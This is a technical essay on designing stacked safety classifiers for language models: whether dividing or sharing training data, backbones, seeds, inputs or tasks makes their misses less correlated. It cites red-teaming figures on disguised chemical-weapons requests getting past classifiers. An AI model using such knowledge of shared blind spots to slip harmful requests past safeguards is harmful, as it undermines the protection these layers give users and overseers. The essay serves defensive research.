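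Adding teachers divides the data more finely, but it narrowed the gap between groups because noise is less likely to change the result of a larger vote. This does not show that splitting the data is harmless to small groups. Tran and colleagues measured the gap by comparing a student model trained on noisy votes with one trained on the same teachers' votes without noise. Both students learned from teachers with partial data, so the comparison can't detect harm from the split itself. Very large numbers of teachers did lower overall accuracy, with or without noise, and Tran and colleagues believe this happened because each teacher had less data.

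The SISA method is more relevant here because it adds no noise. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced it as a way to delete someone's data without retraining every model. Each model trains on its own disjoint part of the data, so a deletion requires retraining only one of them. *FairSISA* reports that SISA can make language models less fair. *Intelligent techniques Lecture12*, a set of university slides, states that in medical imaging SISA's performance drops significantly for underrepresented classes. This is the expected pattern, but lecture slides are weak evidence for it.

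These ensembles also pool their members' predictions, so four classifiers trained without examples of a subtype can outvote the one trained with them. That can't happen under the OR rule, so the drop in the slides could be larger than the drop in a stack with equally uneven data.

### Dividing rare examples evenly, or sharing them

A stratified split gives each layer half of the examples in every category. It prevents the unlucky splits in the table above, but an even division can be worse than an uneven one. Suppose a layer misses 10% of a subtype after training on six examples, 25% after three and 60% after none.

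| Where the six examples go | First layer misses | Second layer misses | Assumed φ | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six to both layers | 10% | 10% | 0.60 | 6.4% |
| All six to one layer | 10% | 60% | 0.20 | 8.9% |
| Three to each layer | 25% | 25% | 0.30 | 11.9% |

Dividing the examples evenly does worst here because neither layer has enough examples to learn the subtype. It would beat giving all six to one layer if three examples were enough to bring the miss rate below about 20%, and it would beat sharing them if three were enough to bring the rate below about 16%.

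A hybrid arrangement gives both layers every rare example and divides only the common ones. Sharing an example requires no extra labelling. If 100 of the 20,000 prompts are about rare harms, each layer trains on those 100 and half of the other 19,900, or 10,050 in all. The layers keep nearly all of the separation in their common examples, and rare harms make up about 1% of each layer's data instead of 0.5%.

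If both layers train on the same 100 examples, any mislabelled or planted example among them reaches both. But 100 is few enough that the developer can have someone check each one carefully.

The developer should also share harmless examples that resemble these between the layers. The constitution that Sharma and colleagues wrote for chemical weapons lists forbidden subjects but also permitted ones, such as household chemicals and school chemistry, because classifiers otherwise refuse too much. Even so, their classifiers added more refusals to chemistry questions than to ordinary traffic. A layer trained on the dangerous examples but only half of the harmless ones might block more legitimate chemistry, and under the OR rule the whole stack would block whatever that layer blocked.

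The hybrid also requires the developer to know which examples are rare. This is easy when the rare examples have their own labelled category, but hard when they are a subtype within one, such as a handful of prompts about one pathogen among thousands about weapons. Grouping prompts by similarity before the split could find some of these clusters. The argument for the hybrid is still theoretical, since none of the experiments described so far tests one.

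### Synthetic examples and their common source

Synthetic data can remove the shortage. Sharma and colleagues generated theirs with a helpful-only model, a language model not trained to refuse harmful requests, so they could produce many examples of every subject in their constitution. Randomly splitting 2,000 synthetic examples of a subtype between two layers gives each about 1,000, with virtually no risk that either gets none.

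The resulting classifiers blocked most attacks that used disguises absent from their training data. The protected system refused over 95% of 5,681 such attempts to obtain chemical-weapons information, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. All the attempts targeted the same ten questions, so they test new disguises much more thoroughly than new subjects.

At this scale, the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues trained on larger fractions of the synthetic data still caught substantially more attacks at a fixed false-alarm rate. The flat average curves for NVIDIA's guards are therefore a poor guide to this kind of classifier. However, Cunningham and colleagues trained their activation probe on about a quarter of its dataset, and more examples did not improve it.

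A developer could therefore divide a synthetic pool unevenly, with a quarter for the probe and three-quarters for a fine-tuned classifier. Complete separation would also require separate labels. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe to reproduce the scores of another fine-tuned classifier, which would pass that classifier's mistakes on to the probe. Training on the original labels from the synthetic pipeline worked about as well.

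If a synthetic pool is split in half at random, both halves still come from the same generator and have the same gaps. For example, the constitution may omit a route to a weapon, or the generator may always describe that route in the same textbook language. Anthropic's later steps extend the same pool, since the attack generator starts from requests that the first step produced.

Starting from an outside list of subjects makes coverage depend less on what a model writes. Choi and colleagues collected technical terms from Wikipedia and used GPT-4o to write harmful prompts about each one. But they also used GPT-4o to remove terms it classified as irrelevant to harm before three people reviewed the rest, so a dangerous term that GPT-4o misclassified could be removed before any reviewer saw it.

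A developer could create two separate synthetic sources by having two teams of specialists each write a list of dangerous subjects and generate examples with a different model. This would address both gaps in a single list and recurring patterns in one model's output, but it would also give twice as many people access to hazardous material.

A second layer can stop attacks that the first misses even when both are trained on data from the same source. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme, in which outsiders tried to break the system. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time without classifiers, 2% with the prompt classifier and 0.5% with the response classifier as well. The second layer stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that succeeded against the first alone, although both were trained on the same synthetic data. However, the two layers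 classified different text. The thresholds were also so strict that the system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so a usable system might gain less from its second layer.

### Testing with few examples

Every real example that the developer uses for training is one fewer for testing. If a stack has a miss rate of p, the chance that it catches all of n independent test prompts is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still consistent with a perfect result at the 95% level satisfies

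(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n. A stack that catches all 300 test prompts of one subtype could miss up to 1% of such prompts, and one that catches all 30 could miss nearly 10%. With only six prompts the approximation is rough, and the exact bound is 39%. A developer who trains on three of the six and tests on the other three can rule out only miss rates above 63%.

Testing whether a split has raised the joint miss rate takes far more prompts. A developer would need roughly 1,700 independent test prompts of that subtype for each stack to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between joint miss rates of 6.4% and 8.9%, or somewhat fewer if both stacks are tested on the same prompts. Nobody has that many real requests for a rare weapon subtype, so the developer has to decide how to divide the examples largely without a direct test.

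Rewording the same few requests adds test prompts but not subjects. Even if a stack had caught all 5,681 attempts in Anthropic's test, it would have succeeded on only ten questions. If those ten were a random sample of chemical-weapons questions, at least one disguise of the same kinds could still get through on up to 26% of such questions. The questions also vary a lot in difficulty. In the red-teaming programme, four reports contained a successful attack on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest.

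If one generator writes both the synthetic training data and the test prompts, any subject it never covers is missing from both, and the stack's score will be too high. Cunningham and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing on about 7,000 exchanges written by human attackers, none of whose work had entered the training data. Excluding attackers this way is stricter than holding back random exchanges, because one attacker's prompts often resemble each other.

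Without using any of the rarest examples, a developer can also measure how a layer handles a subject absent from its training data. The developer removes a dangerous subtype with plenty of data from one layer's training set, then counts how many of that subtype's prompts get past that layer and how many get past both. Repeating this for several subtypes replaces the assumed 60% miss rate and φ of 0.20 with measured values, although the rarest subtypes may still be harder to catch than the ones removed.

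## How a shared pretrained backbone limits what separate data can do

A guard model may catch harmful prompts of a kind missing from its training data, because its backbone learned about the subject in pretraining. In NVIDIA's tests, the backbone reached most of the guard's F1 score before any fine-tuning. From a few thousand labels, such a model mostly learns which of the things it already recognises count as harmful. Two layers built on the same backbone share its knowledge and its gaps, however the developer divides the labels between them.

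### Frozen features

In the simplest case, the backbone's parameters stay fixed. For each input x, the backbone computes a list of numbers h(x), called features, and the developer trains only a linear head, which is a list of weights w:

score = w · h(x)

The simplest activation probes work this way. Two layers on the same frozen backbone have identical features and differ only in w.

If the backbone gives a harmful prompt almost the same features as a harmless one, every head gives the two prompts almost the same score. Suppose the backbone processes a language poorly and represents a request for explosives in that language much like a request for a recipe. A head then can't block the first request without also blocking the second, whatever data it was trained on.

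Heads trained on random halves of one pool also score a prompt similarly when the backbone does distinguish it from other prompts. With unlimited data from one source, training would converge on a single best head for the backbone's features. A head trained on 10,000 examples gives each prompt the best head's score plus a sampling error, and only the sampling errors are independent between the halves.

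Suppose both layers block at 0.50 and the sampling error in each layer's score has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the best head scores a harmful prompt at 0.30, both layers almost always miss it. If the best head scores it at 0.48, each layer misses it 66% of the time and both miss it 43% of the time. The split helps mainly with prompts just below the threshold, and the developer could catch many of those by slightly lowering the threshold of a single layer. Separately sourced data can do more, since the best head may differ between sources, but it can't help the layers separate prompts that the shared features don't distinguish.

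### Full fine-tuning

Developers usually adjust the backbone's own parameters when they train a guard model. Write θ₀ for the parameters after pretraining and Δ for the change that fine-tuning makes. If the change is small,

score(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ score(x; θ₀) + Δ · g(x)

where g(x) lists how quickly the score changes with each parameter at θ₀. This is a linear head again, with g(x) as the features. Two layers that start from the same θ₀ share these features too. But there are now as many features as parameters, so the layers can learn many distinctions that a head on frozen features can't. If training moves the parameters far from θ₀, the approximation fails and each layer can develop features of its own.

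*Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) reports that fine-tuning one language model several times with different seeds tends to give only a marginal ensemble gain, because the parameters end up close to where they started. Adding a lot of noise to the parameters would make the models differ more but would also make them less accurate.

### Varying the data with one backbone

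*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared three ways of making models fine-tuned from one backbone differ: random starting weights for the head, a different order of examples, and independently drawn samples of 10% of the data. It measured how often two models gave the same answer, both on data from the training distribution and on data from outside it.

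Accuracy usually falls on unfamiliar data, and if two models' errors are independent enough, their agreement falls too. Agreement fell in step with accuracy for models with random heads, but for models trained on separate samples, agreement stayed almost as high as on familiar data, so those models were making many of the same new errors.

In an invented example, two stacked classifiers each miss 25% of an unfamiliar kind of harmful prompt. If they agree on 93% of these prompts, 21.5% get past both, compared with 12.5% if they agree on only 75%.

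The paper used agreement between models to predict their accuracy on the unfamiliar data. When models agree too much, the prediction is poor, so its error roughly indicates how alike the models were. The table gives that error as a percentage of the true value.

| Unfamiliar data | Parameters trained | Random heads | Different order | Separate samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs | Head only | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
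| Questions on Amazon reviews | All | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Questions on Reddit posts | All | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| Pairs of sentences | All | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

The paper describes the contrast as less stark when all parameters were trained, as the approximation above would suggest. The result counts against random splits, since changing the random head made the models differ more than changing the sample of examples did. However, the experiment varied one thing at a time, so the models with separate samples had the same random head. Real layers would normally differ in both, and would therefore differ more than these models did. The fully fine-tuned language models in the table were also small by current standards.

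A study of models without a backbone gives better support for the first premise, that shared training data causes shared errors. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) trained simple models on tables of credit and census data, either all on the same n people or each on its own n people. They then divided the rate at which every model failed on the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent.

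This ratio was generally higher when the models had trained on data from the same people, even though error rates were nearly identical in both conditions. Sharing examples therefore seems to cause some shared failures by itself. The difference was small or reversed in some tests, and it disappeared as the training sets grew, as expected if it came from sampling error. The models in each group predicted different things about a person, such as employment and health insurance, so they were less alike than two safety classifiers would be.

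Bommasani and colleagues also tested shared backbones on photographs of faces. Models with linear heads on one frozen backbone failed together more than models fully fine-tuned from it. Models trained from scratch on the photographs failed together even more. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that these models learned peculiarities of that one dataset, which pretraining on broader data helps avoid. A common backbone can therefore prevent some shared errors while causing others.

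### Changing the backbone

Older work on images suggests that pretraining models differently makes their errors more independent. In *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020) built ensembles for 19 classification tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each. They didn't split the labels among the models because they considered that impractical with so few.

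| Members of the ensemble | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network, no ensemble | 70.6% |
| One pretrained network, fine-tuned with different seeds | 74.9% |
| One pretrained network, fine-tuned with different settings | 75.6% |
| Networks pretrained on the same data with different seeds | 76.5% |
| Networks pretrained with different seeds or on different data | 76.8% |

Ensembles can still help when their members share a backbone, since most of the improvement over a single network came without changing it. The networks in the fourth row had the same architecture and pretraining data, yet together they did almost as well as the more varied set. Starting from the same pretrained parameters therefore seems to limit an ensemble, apart from any gaps in the pretraining data.

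*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 image models with one standard network. The main comparison included only models with accuracy between 74% and 78%, so that differences in quality wouldn't distort the result. The share of images that only one model of a pair classified correctly was lowest when the models differed only in their random starting weights. It rose with different training settings, architectures and training objectives, and was highest with different large-scale training data. A model with 76.5% accuracy and another with 75.5% reached 83.4% when combined.

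This doesn't directly support giving each layer its own labels, because the data were huge collections such as captioned web images, which correspond to a backbone's pretraining data rather than to 10,000 labelled prompts. The categories also overlap, since the pairs with the least similar errors tended to differ in both training data and objective.

### Shared errors among language models

Language models from different companies have different backbones, but they still make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

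| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 0.423 | 0.127 |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 0.60 | 0.333 |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a base architecture added 7.6 percentage points to the rate at which two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, and sharing a developer added 6.6. Typical pairs that shared neither still agreed on 39.8% of their joint errors, about three times the rate expected by chance. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after controlling for shared architecture and developer. If the same holds for guard models, improving both layers could make their remaining errors more alike.

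Models from different companies can make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounts for this by estimating how tempting each question's wrong answers were to other models, then tests whether models that write differently also fail together less often.

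Tieman and Markou compared two models' writing by compressing responses to the same open-ended prompts, both separately and joined together. If two responses each compress to 1,000 bytes and the joined text compresses to 1,500, the second response adds 500 bytes, which gives a distance of 0.5. Responses that share more patterns have a smaller distance. Tieman and Markou removed the part of the distance that remained when they scrambled the order of the bytes, which left differences in how the text is organised.

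Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, greater distance went with fewer shared failures. The average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar fifth of pairs to 0.086 for the least similar fifth. The study had no data on how developers trained the models, so the difference can't be attributed to backbones or data. Its correction also doesn't remove the overlap caused by some questions being harder than others.

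In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model forecast the outcomes of 568 yes/no questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect one forecaster with some noise.

That conclusion is too strong, because the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters each give those events an average probability of 64% and the others 36%. Their forecasts vary independently around those averages, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They would be about as accurate as Spiro's models, and their errors would have a correlation of about 0.76. Yet among the events that happened, their errors would be uncorrelated. φ doesn't have this problem, because a developer calculates it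 from harmful inputs only.

### Errors that come from the test

Shared errors can also come from how a test presents its questions. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, beyond what the models' overall skill explains. Such groups might mean that several models lack the same knowledge.

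When one model answered the same questions repeatedly, groups appeared only if all the answers in a round shared a random seed or the worked examples in the prompt. Across 24 models, the largest pattern followed the letter of the correct answer. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern followed the letters, not the questions. The pattern depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time.

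Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four arrangements of the options. The remaining pattern was barely significant at the 5% level, and it disappeared when Ali kept only one from each group of closely related models, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. This fits the idea that near-copies share errors, but Ali didn't test why those models failed on the same questions.

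Letter preferences could have raised the agreement that Kim and colleagues measured. On a four-option question, if two models each choose the same letter for 60% of their wrong answers and split the rest evenly, they agree on 44% of joint errors instead of 33%. To reach the Helm average of 60%, they would have to choose that letter about 75% of the time. Letter preference is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, especially as agreement was highest among the most accurate models.

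The two studies also measure different things. Ali's test accounts for some questions being harder than others, so its results are consistent with models often failing on the same hard questions. The test can also miss real gaps. When Ali simulated a second skill, half as strong as overall skill, on 125 science and mathematics questions, the test detected it only about a fifth of the time. Two safety classifiers could share a blind spot narrower than that.

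### From question answering to harm classification

If classifiers can only answer "harmful" or "harmless", two layers that both miss a harmful prompt always give the same wrong answer, so the agreement in Kim and colleagues' main result would be 100%. The measure that matters for a stack is how often both layers are wrong about the same prompt.

Their other figures allow a rough estimate of φ. On Helm, two typical models from different companies gave the same answer to 69.0% of all questions, to 24.0% of the questions that at least one got wrong, and to 60.2% of the questions that both got wrong. These figures imply that each model was wrong on about 29% of questions and that both were wrong on about 16%, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. This gives a φ of about 0.40. The same calculation for Hugging Face gives about 0.45 for models with different developers and architectures,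 and about 0.55 for models that share only an architecture.

These values are close to those for the chat models Yang used to judge agents' actions, which suggests that the results may roughly carry over. But the values include the effect of question difficulty, and two models can share an architecture without sharing pretrained parameters. The models also got between a quarter and a little over half of the questions wrong. A good safety classifier misses far less, and its misses may overlap more or less than errors on an exam. These models also hadn't trained on controlled sets of labels for the task, so the comparison can't measure how much separate labels would help.

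### An experiment with four cells

A developer could separate the effects of backbone and data by training classifiers on every combination of two backbones and two labelled datasets. Each classifier would train on the same number of examples, with its own random seed and initial head weights. The backbones should produce similar miss rates, because unequal miss rates limit φ. Every pair of classifiers would fall into one of four groups, depending on whether the two share a backbone and whether they share data.

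The table shows five patterns that the developer might find. All the values of φ are invented.

| Same backbone, same data | Same backbone, different data | Different backbone, same data | Different backbone, different data | What it means for the second premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.33 | It holds whichever backbones the layers use |
| 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | It nearly fails, because the backbone causes most of the avoidable overlap |
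| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 | It holds for a shared backbone, but a second backbone does as well |
| 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.35 | It holds only if the backbones differ too |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | It nearly fails, because most of the overlap has another cause, such as difficulty |

The frozen-feature argument predicts the second pattern for random halves of one pool. With separately sourced data, the first or fourth seems more plausible, since each layer can learn something from its own source that the other source lacks. The developer should therefore run the experiment both with random halves and with datasets from different sources. The test prompts should include unfamiliar attacks, because two models that make different errors on familiar data can still make the same errors on those attacks.

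Two classifiers for each combination of backbone and dataset make eight in total. They form 28 pairs: four share both backbone and data, eight share only the backbone, eight share only the data, and eight share neither. If each classifier took as long to train as NVIDIA's guards, all eight would take between 8 and 32 hours on eight GPUs. Building a large enough test set is harder. With 1,000 harmful prompts and a 10% miss rate, each pair's φ has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so the developer couldn't reliably tell 0.60 from 0.57. Adding pairs helps only a little, because they are all tested on the same prompts.

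The developer could add a third backbone with the same architecture and pretraining data as the first but a different pretraining seed. This could show whether layers fail together because they start from the same parameters or because their backbones learned from the same text. Comparing two backbones from different companies can't separate these causes, since both may have learned from much of the same public web.

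## Ways to make layers differ without dividing the data

A developer with 20,000 labelled prompts can train both layers on all of them and vary something else, such as the random seed, the backbone, what each layer reads, the training task or the training objective. The fifth premise is that no such method loses less accuracy than separate data while making the layers' misses as independent. Most of the evidence comes from ensembles that average scores, take a vote or learn how to combine their members, and some of it doesn't apply to a stack that follows the OR rule.

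### Different random seeds

The easiest change is to train each layer with a different random seed. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) investigated why this alone makes networks differ. Very different weights can fit the same training data about equally well, and which weights training reaches depends on the initial ones.

Fort and colleagues compared image classifiers from separate training runs with snapshots saved during a single run. The snapshots made similar predictions, while classifiers from separate runs had almost unrelated weights and disagreed much more. Altering a finished network's weights, for example by randomly switching off some of its units, produced less disagreement than separate runs did for the same loss of accuracy. Varying the starting weights increased disagreement more than varying the order of the examples. Separately started networks still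 disagreed less than they would have if their predictions had been independent.

Guard models probably gain less from a new seed than networks trained from scratch, because they share a pretrained starting point. In one test by Fort and colleagues, networks collected from a single starting point varied less than networks that each had their own.

Fine-tuned classifiers still differ, though. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the seed, and kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published model. At least two of these versions gave opposite decisions on roughly 30% of texts, including some on which the human annotators had been unanimous.

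The 30% figure overstates how much two layers would differ, because a text counts as a conflict even if only one of the 35 versions differs from the rest. Two versions picked at random would disagree on 1.7% of all texts if every conflict involved a single differing version, and on about 15% if the versions always split as evenly as possible. The 30% also includes harmless texts, where disagreement causes false alarms in a stack.

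Changing the seed can also change whose content a classifier gets wrong. In *Your fairness may vary* (2021), one toxicity classifier's balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 across seeds, but a measure of its fairness between groups ranged from 0.11 to 0.30.

Training the two layers of a stack from different random seeds adds no compute when the stack runs. It can make the layers miss different prompts when the misses result from chance in training, but it can't help with prompts that the backbone doesn't distinguish or that the training data mislabels.

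### Different backbones

A second backbone can detect things that the first one doesn't. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Safety From Within* with SIREN, a classifier that reads a language model's activations. SIREN first trains a simple probe at each depth of the model and keeps the activations that the probes rely on most. A small neural network then learns to classify text from those activations, with more weight on the depths whose probes did best.

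Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on four backbones, two Qwen and two Llama, using the same seven datasets for each. They then combined the classifiers in all eleven possible ways. The table shows the average F1, in percent, for all six pairs and the two best larger combinations.

| Backbones combined | Families | Combined F1 | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B, Qwen 4B | Same | 87.0 | 86.7 |
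| Llama 1B, Llama 8B | Same | 85.8 | 86.3 |
| Qwen 0.6B, Llama 1B | Mixed | 86.5 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 4B, Llama 1B | Mixed | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen 0.6B, Llama 8B | Mixed | 85.2 | 86.3 |
| Qwen 4B, Llama 8B | Mixed | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Qwen 0.6B, Qwen 4B, Llama 1B | Mixed | 87.7 | 86.7 |
| All four | Mixed | 87.4 | 86.7 |

The best combination beat the best single classifier by one point, though some of that gain may be luck, since its score is the highest of eleven. The table doesn't support a general advantage for mixing families, although Jiao and colleagues report that mixed pairs tended to beat same-family pairs. The best pair was mixed, but the four mixed pairs average 86.05, compared with 86.4 for the two same-family pairs.

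Every pair that included Llama 8B did worse than its better member alone, even though another small network, trained on held-out examples, combined the scores. A stack instead uses the OR rule, which lets any layer block a prompt by itself, so the F1 scores don't show how many harmful prompts would get past two SIREN layers.

In *HeteroGuard*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) prompted chat models to act as judges, without fine-tuning them. The system flagged a response if at least two of three judges, each from a different model family, classified it as harmful. They tested all 20 trios from a pool of six judges on responses that five other models gave to 5,000 prompts. For comparison, they used three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, whose verdicts could differ only through random sampling.

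| Model that wrote the responses | Miss rate, different judges | Miss rate, three copies | False alarms, different judges | False alarms, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 56.4% | 50.4% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 58.6% | 48.6% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 78.4% | 69.4% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.5% | 62.1% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.8% | 63.4% | 12.9% | 4.8% |

The figures for different judges are medians over the 20 trios. In every row, the arrangement with fewer misses has more false alarms, so the comparison doesn't show that either is better at a fixed false-alarm rate. It also doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quality, because all three copies are Llama and the trios include better and worse judges.

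One example from Chen and colleagues shows how a second backbone can help. All three Llama copies passed a story about humiliating a boy, which the reference model had labelled harmful, while judges based on Qwen and Gemma flagged it. Under the OR rule, either the Qwen or the Gemma judge alone would have blocked it. But the rule would also block everything that only one judge flagged, and Chen and colleagues found that such responses were much less likely to be harmful than those that two judges flagged.

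Giving a layer a different backbone is a poor choice if that backbone is much weaker. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) tested over 1,000 image ensembles and found that mixed architectures did slightly better than copies of one architecture when their members were equally good. Using more capable networks helped far more, even though those networks disagreed less. These ensembles averaged their members' predictions, but the warning applies even more strongly to a stack, because a weak layer uses up part of the false-alarm allowance.

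Using a second backbone of similar size adds little computation when both layers are fully fine-tuned guard models, because they already need two backbone passes. If the layers would otherwise be small heads on one frozen backbone, adding a second one roughly doubles the computation.

### Different inputs

Layers can also differ in whether they read the prompt or the response. If an attacker encodes a question about a weapon but asks for the answer in plain English, a classifier that reads only the prompt may miss the question, while one that reads the response gets ordinary text about the weapon. If the attacker has the answer encoded too, both classifiers may miss it.

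An activation probe can differ from a text classifier trained on the same examples. The clearest evidence is the Anthropic probe described earlier, which agreed less with a fine-tuned classifier than two fine-tuned classifiers agreed with each other.

Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with guard models that other developers had built on the same backbones. With Qwen 4B, SIREN scored 91.2% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, and the guard model scored 78.3%. On WildGuard's test, the guard model scored higher, with 90.6% against SIREN's 88.3%. The two classifiers may have different weaknesses. However, SIREN was trained on examples from all seven test datasets, and the guard models were trained separately, so some of the difference may come from the data.

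In Karne's test, 21 pairs failed to beat the best single classifier. Twelve of them combined a guard model with a classifier that read activations, which is a reason for caution.

The computation needed to run a layer depends on its input. A probe on the main model's activations needs the least, and a classifier that rescores a response as it grows needs more. SIREN on a separate backbone needs one pass through that model, and Jiao and colleagues estimate that a guard model that writes out its verdict uses about four times as much computation as SIREN.

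### Different training tasks and definitions of harm

Two layers can learn different tasks from the same prompts. For instance, one might learn to detect harmful requests and the other to detect known disguises, whatever the subject of the request. The second layer could then flag a disguised request on a subject that the first doesn't recognise. The developer has to have the prompts relabelled for this unless the existing labels record attack types.

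Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, varied the task as well as the model and the training method. Their system classified German tweets from a right-wing extremist network and came first in all four parts of a competition. Nine fine-tuned language models voted on each tweet, and the system chose the label with the most votes.

The nine voters came in three groups of three, each with its own combination of language model, training method and task. Some groups learned to write out the label as text, while others used a classification head. "Generalists" trained on all four parts of the competition and "specialists" on one part. A third kind, the positive-class specialist, trained only on the problematic tweets and learned to tell their categories apart.

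| Task | Share of tweets in the largest class | Score on hidden test (macro-F1) | Estimated loss without the third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to action | 90.9% | 89.56 | 2.3 points |
| Attacks on the democratic order | 87.2% | 71.63 | 8.3 points |
| Violence | 96.8% | 54.84 | 5.7 points |
| Defamation | 87.3% | 83.02 | 3.6 points |

The last column comes from cross-validation on the training data. Steigerwald and colleagues note that part of each loss comes from having fewer voters, so the losses are upper limits on what the third group's variety contributed.

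They credit the system's success to independent errors, but measured how much the voters agreed, not how often they were wrong together. Agreement was lowest for attacks on the democratic order, at 0.142 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The winning ensemble for that task included positive-class specialists, which can't label a tweet harmless and so must disagree with the other voters on the large majority of tweets. These specialists affect a vote only when the other six voters are divided, but under the OR rule they would block every tweet.

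More variety didn't always help, even with voting. For violence, a more varied ensemble scored higher than the eventual winner in cross-validation (66.25 vs. 57.21) but lower on the hidden test (51.10 vs. 54.84), so a developer choosing by cross-validation score would have picked the worse ensemble.

The three voters within a group differed only in which four-fifths of the data they trained on, so any two shared three-quarters of their training examples. In the ensemble for attacks on the democratic order, voters within a group agreed closely, and most disagreement was between groups. Replacing a quarter of the training data therefore seems to change decisions less than changing the model, method or task, though models trained on two halves with no examples in common might differ more.

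Choosing the system's nine voters involved training 469 models, which took about 4,000 GPU-hours, and running all nine in turn takes roughly 6 to 13 seconds per tweet. A two-layer stack would need much less compute, and giving its layers different tasks wouldn't by itself increase the compute needed to run them.

Different definitions of harm carry the same risk as datasets with conflicting rules, so both definitions have to fit within the policy the developer wants to enforce.

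### Penalties that reward disagreement

Negative correlation learning trains the members of an ensemble together and rewards them for differing. In the notation used earlier for the ambiguity decomposition, it minimises

average of (fᵢ − y)² − λ × average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The first term is the members' average squared error, the second is their ambiguity, and λ sets the strength of the reward. Each member in effect trains alone when λ is 0. When λ is 1, the whole expression equals the squared error of the average score, so training no longer requires each member to be accurate by itself.

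Suppose two layers both score a harmful prompt 0.9. Their average squared error is 0.01 and their ambiguity is 0. If the scores change to 1.0 and 0.8, the average squared error rises to 0.02 and the ambiguity to 0.01. This change raises the training loss from 0.01 to 0.015 when λ is 0.5, and leaves it at 0.01 when λ is 1.

Abe and colleagues tested four penalties of this general kind on 574 ensembles of image classifiers. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no statistically significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, a large image collection, three networks reached 71.49% accuracy with no penalty, 71.10% with a moderate one and 70.16% with a strong one.

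Their explanation is that large networks are already right and confident about most inputs. If both members give the correct class a score close to 1, they can differ more only if one of them becomes less accurate. The penalty can't be limited to inputs that the ensemble would get wrong, so it also disturbs correct predictions. Small networks make more uncertain predictions, where disagreement can help. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023), which Abe and colleagues cite as support, shows that one of the penalties can produce degenerate solutions even with small models.

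Fine-tuned guard models are large and classify most prompts correctly, so they probably resemble the large networks. Under the OR rule, disagreement between layers is a problem only on harmless prompts, so a developer could apply the penalty to harmful training examples alone. Abe and colleagues didn't test this, and it would still weaken at least one layer.

The penalty adds no computation at run time, but it links the layers in training, so a developer who updates one layer has to take the other's scores into account.

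### The alternatives beside a disjoint split

The table compares these methods for two layers and a pool of 20,000 labelled prompts. The extra running cost is relative to two guard models with the same backbone and input.

| Method | Labels per layer | Shared errors it can reduce | Extra running cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint split | 10,000 | Those due to which examples chance selected | None | Indirect, and mostly unfavourable for neural networks |
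| Different seeds | 20,000 | Those due to chance in training | None | Good for image ensembles, indirect for guard models |
| Different backbones | 20,000 | Gaps in one backbone's knowledge | Little if the backbones are similar in size | Good for image ensembles, mixed for safety classifiers |
| Different inputs | 20,000 | Disguises that affect only one input | Lower with a probe, higher with a classifier that rescores a growing response | Limited but direct for one probe |
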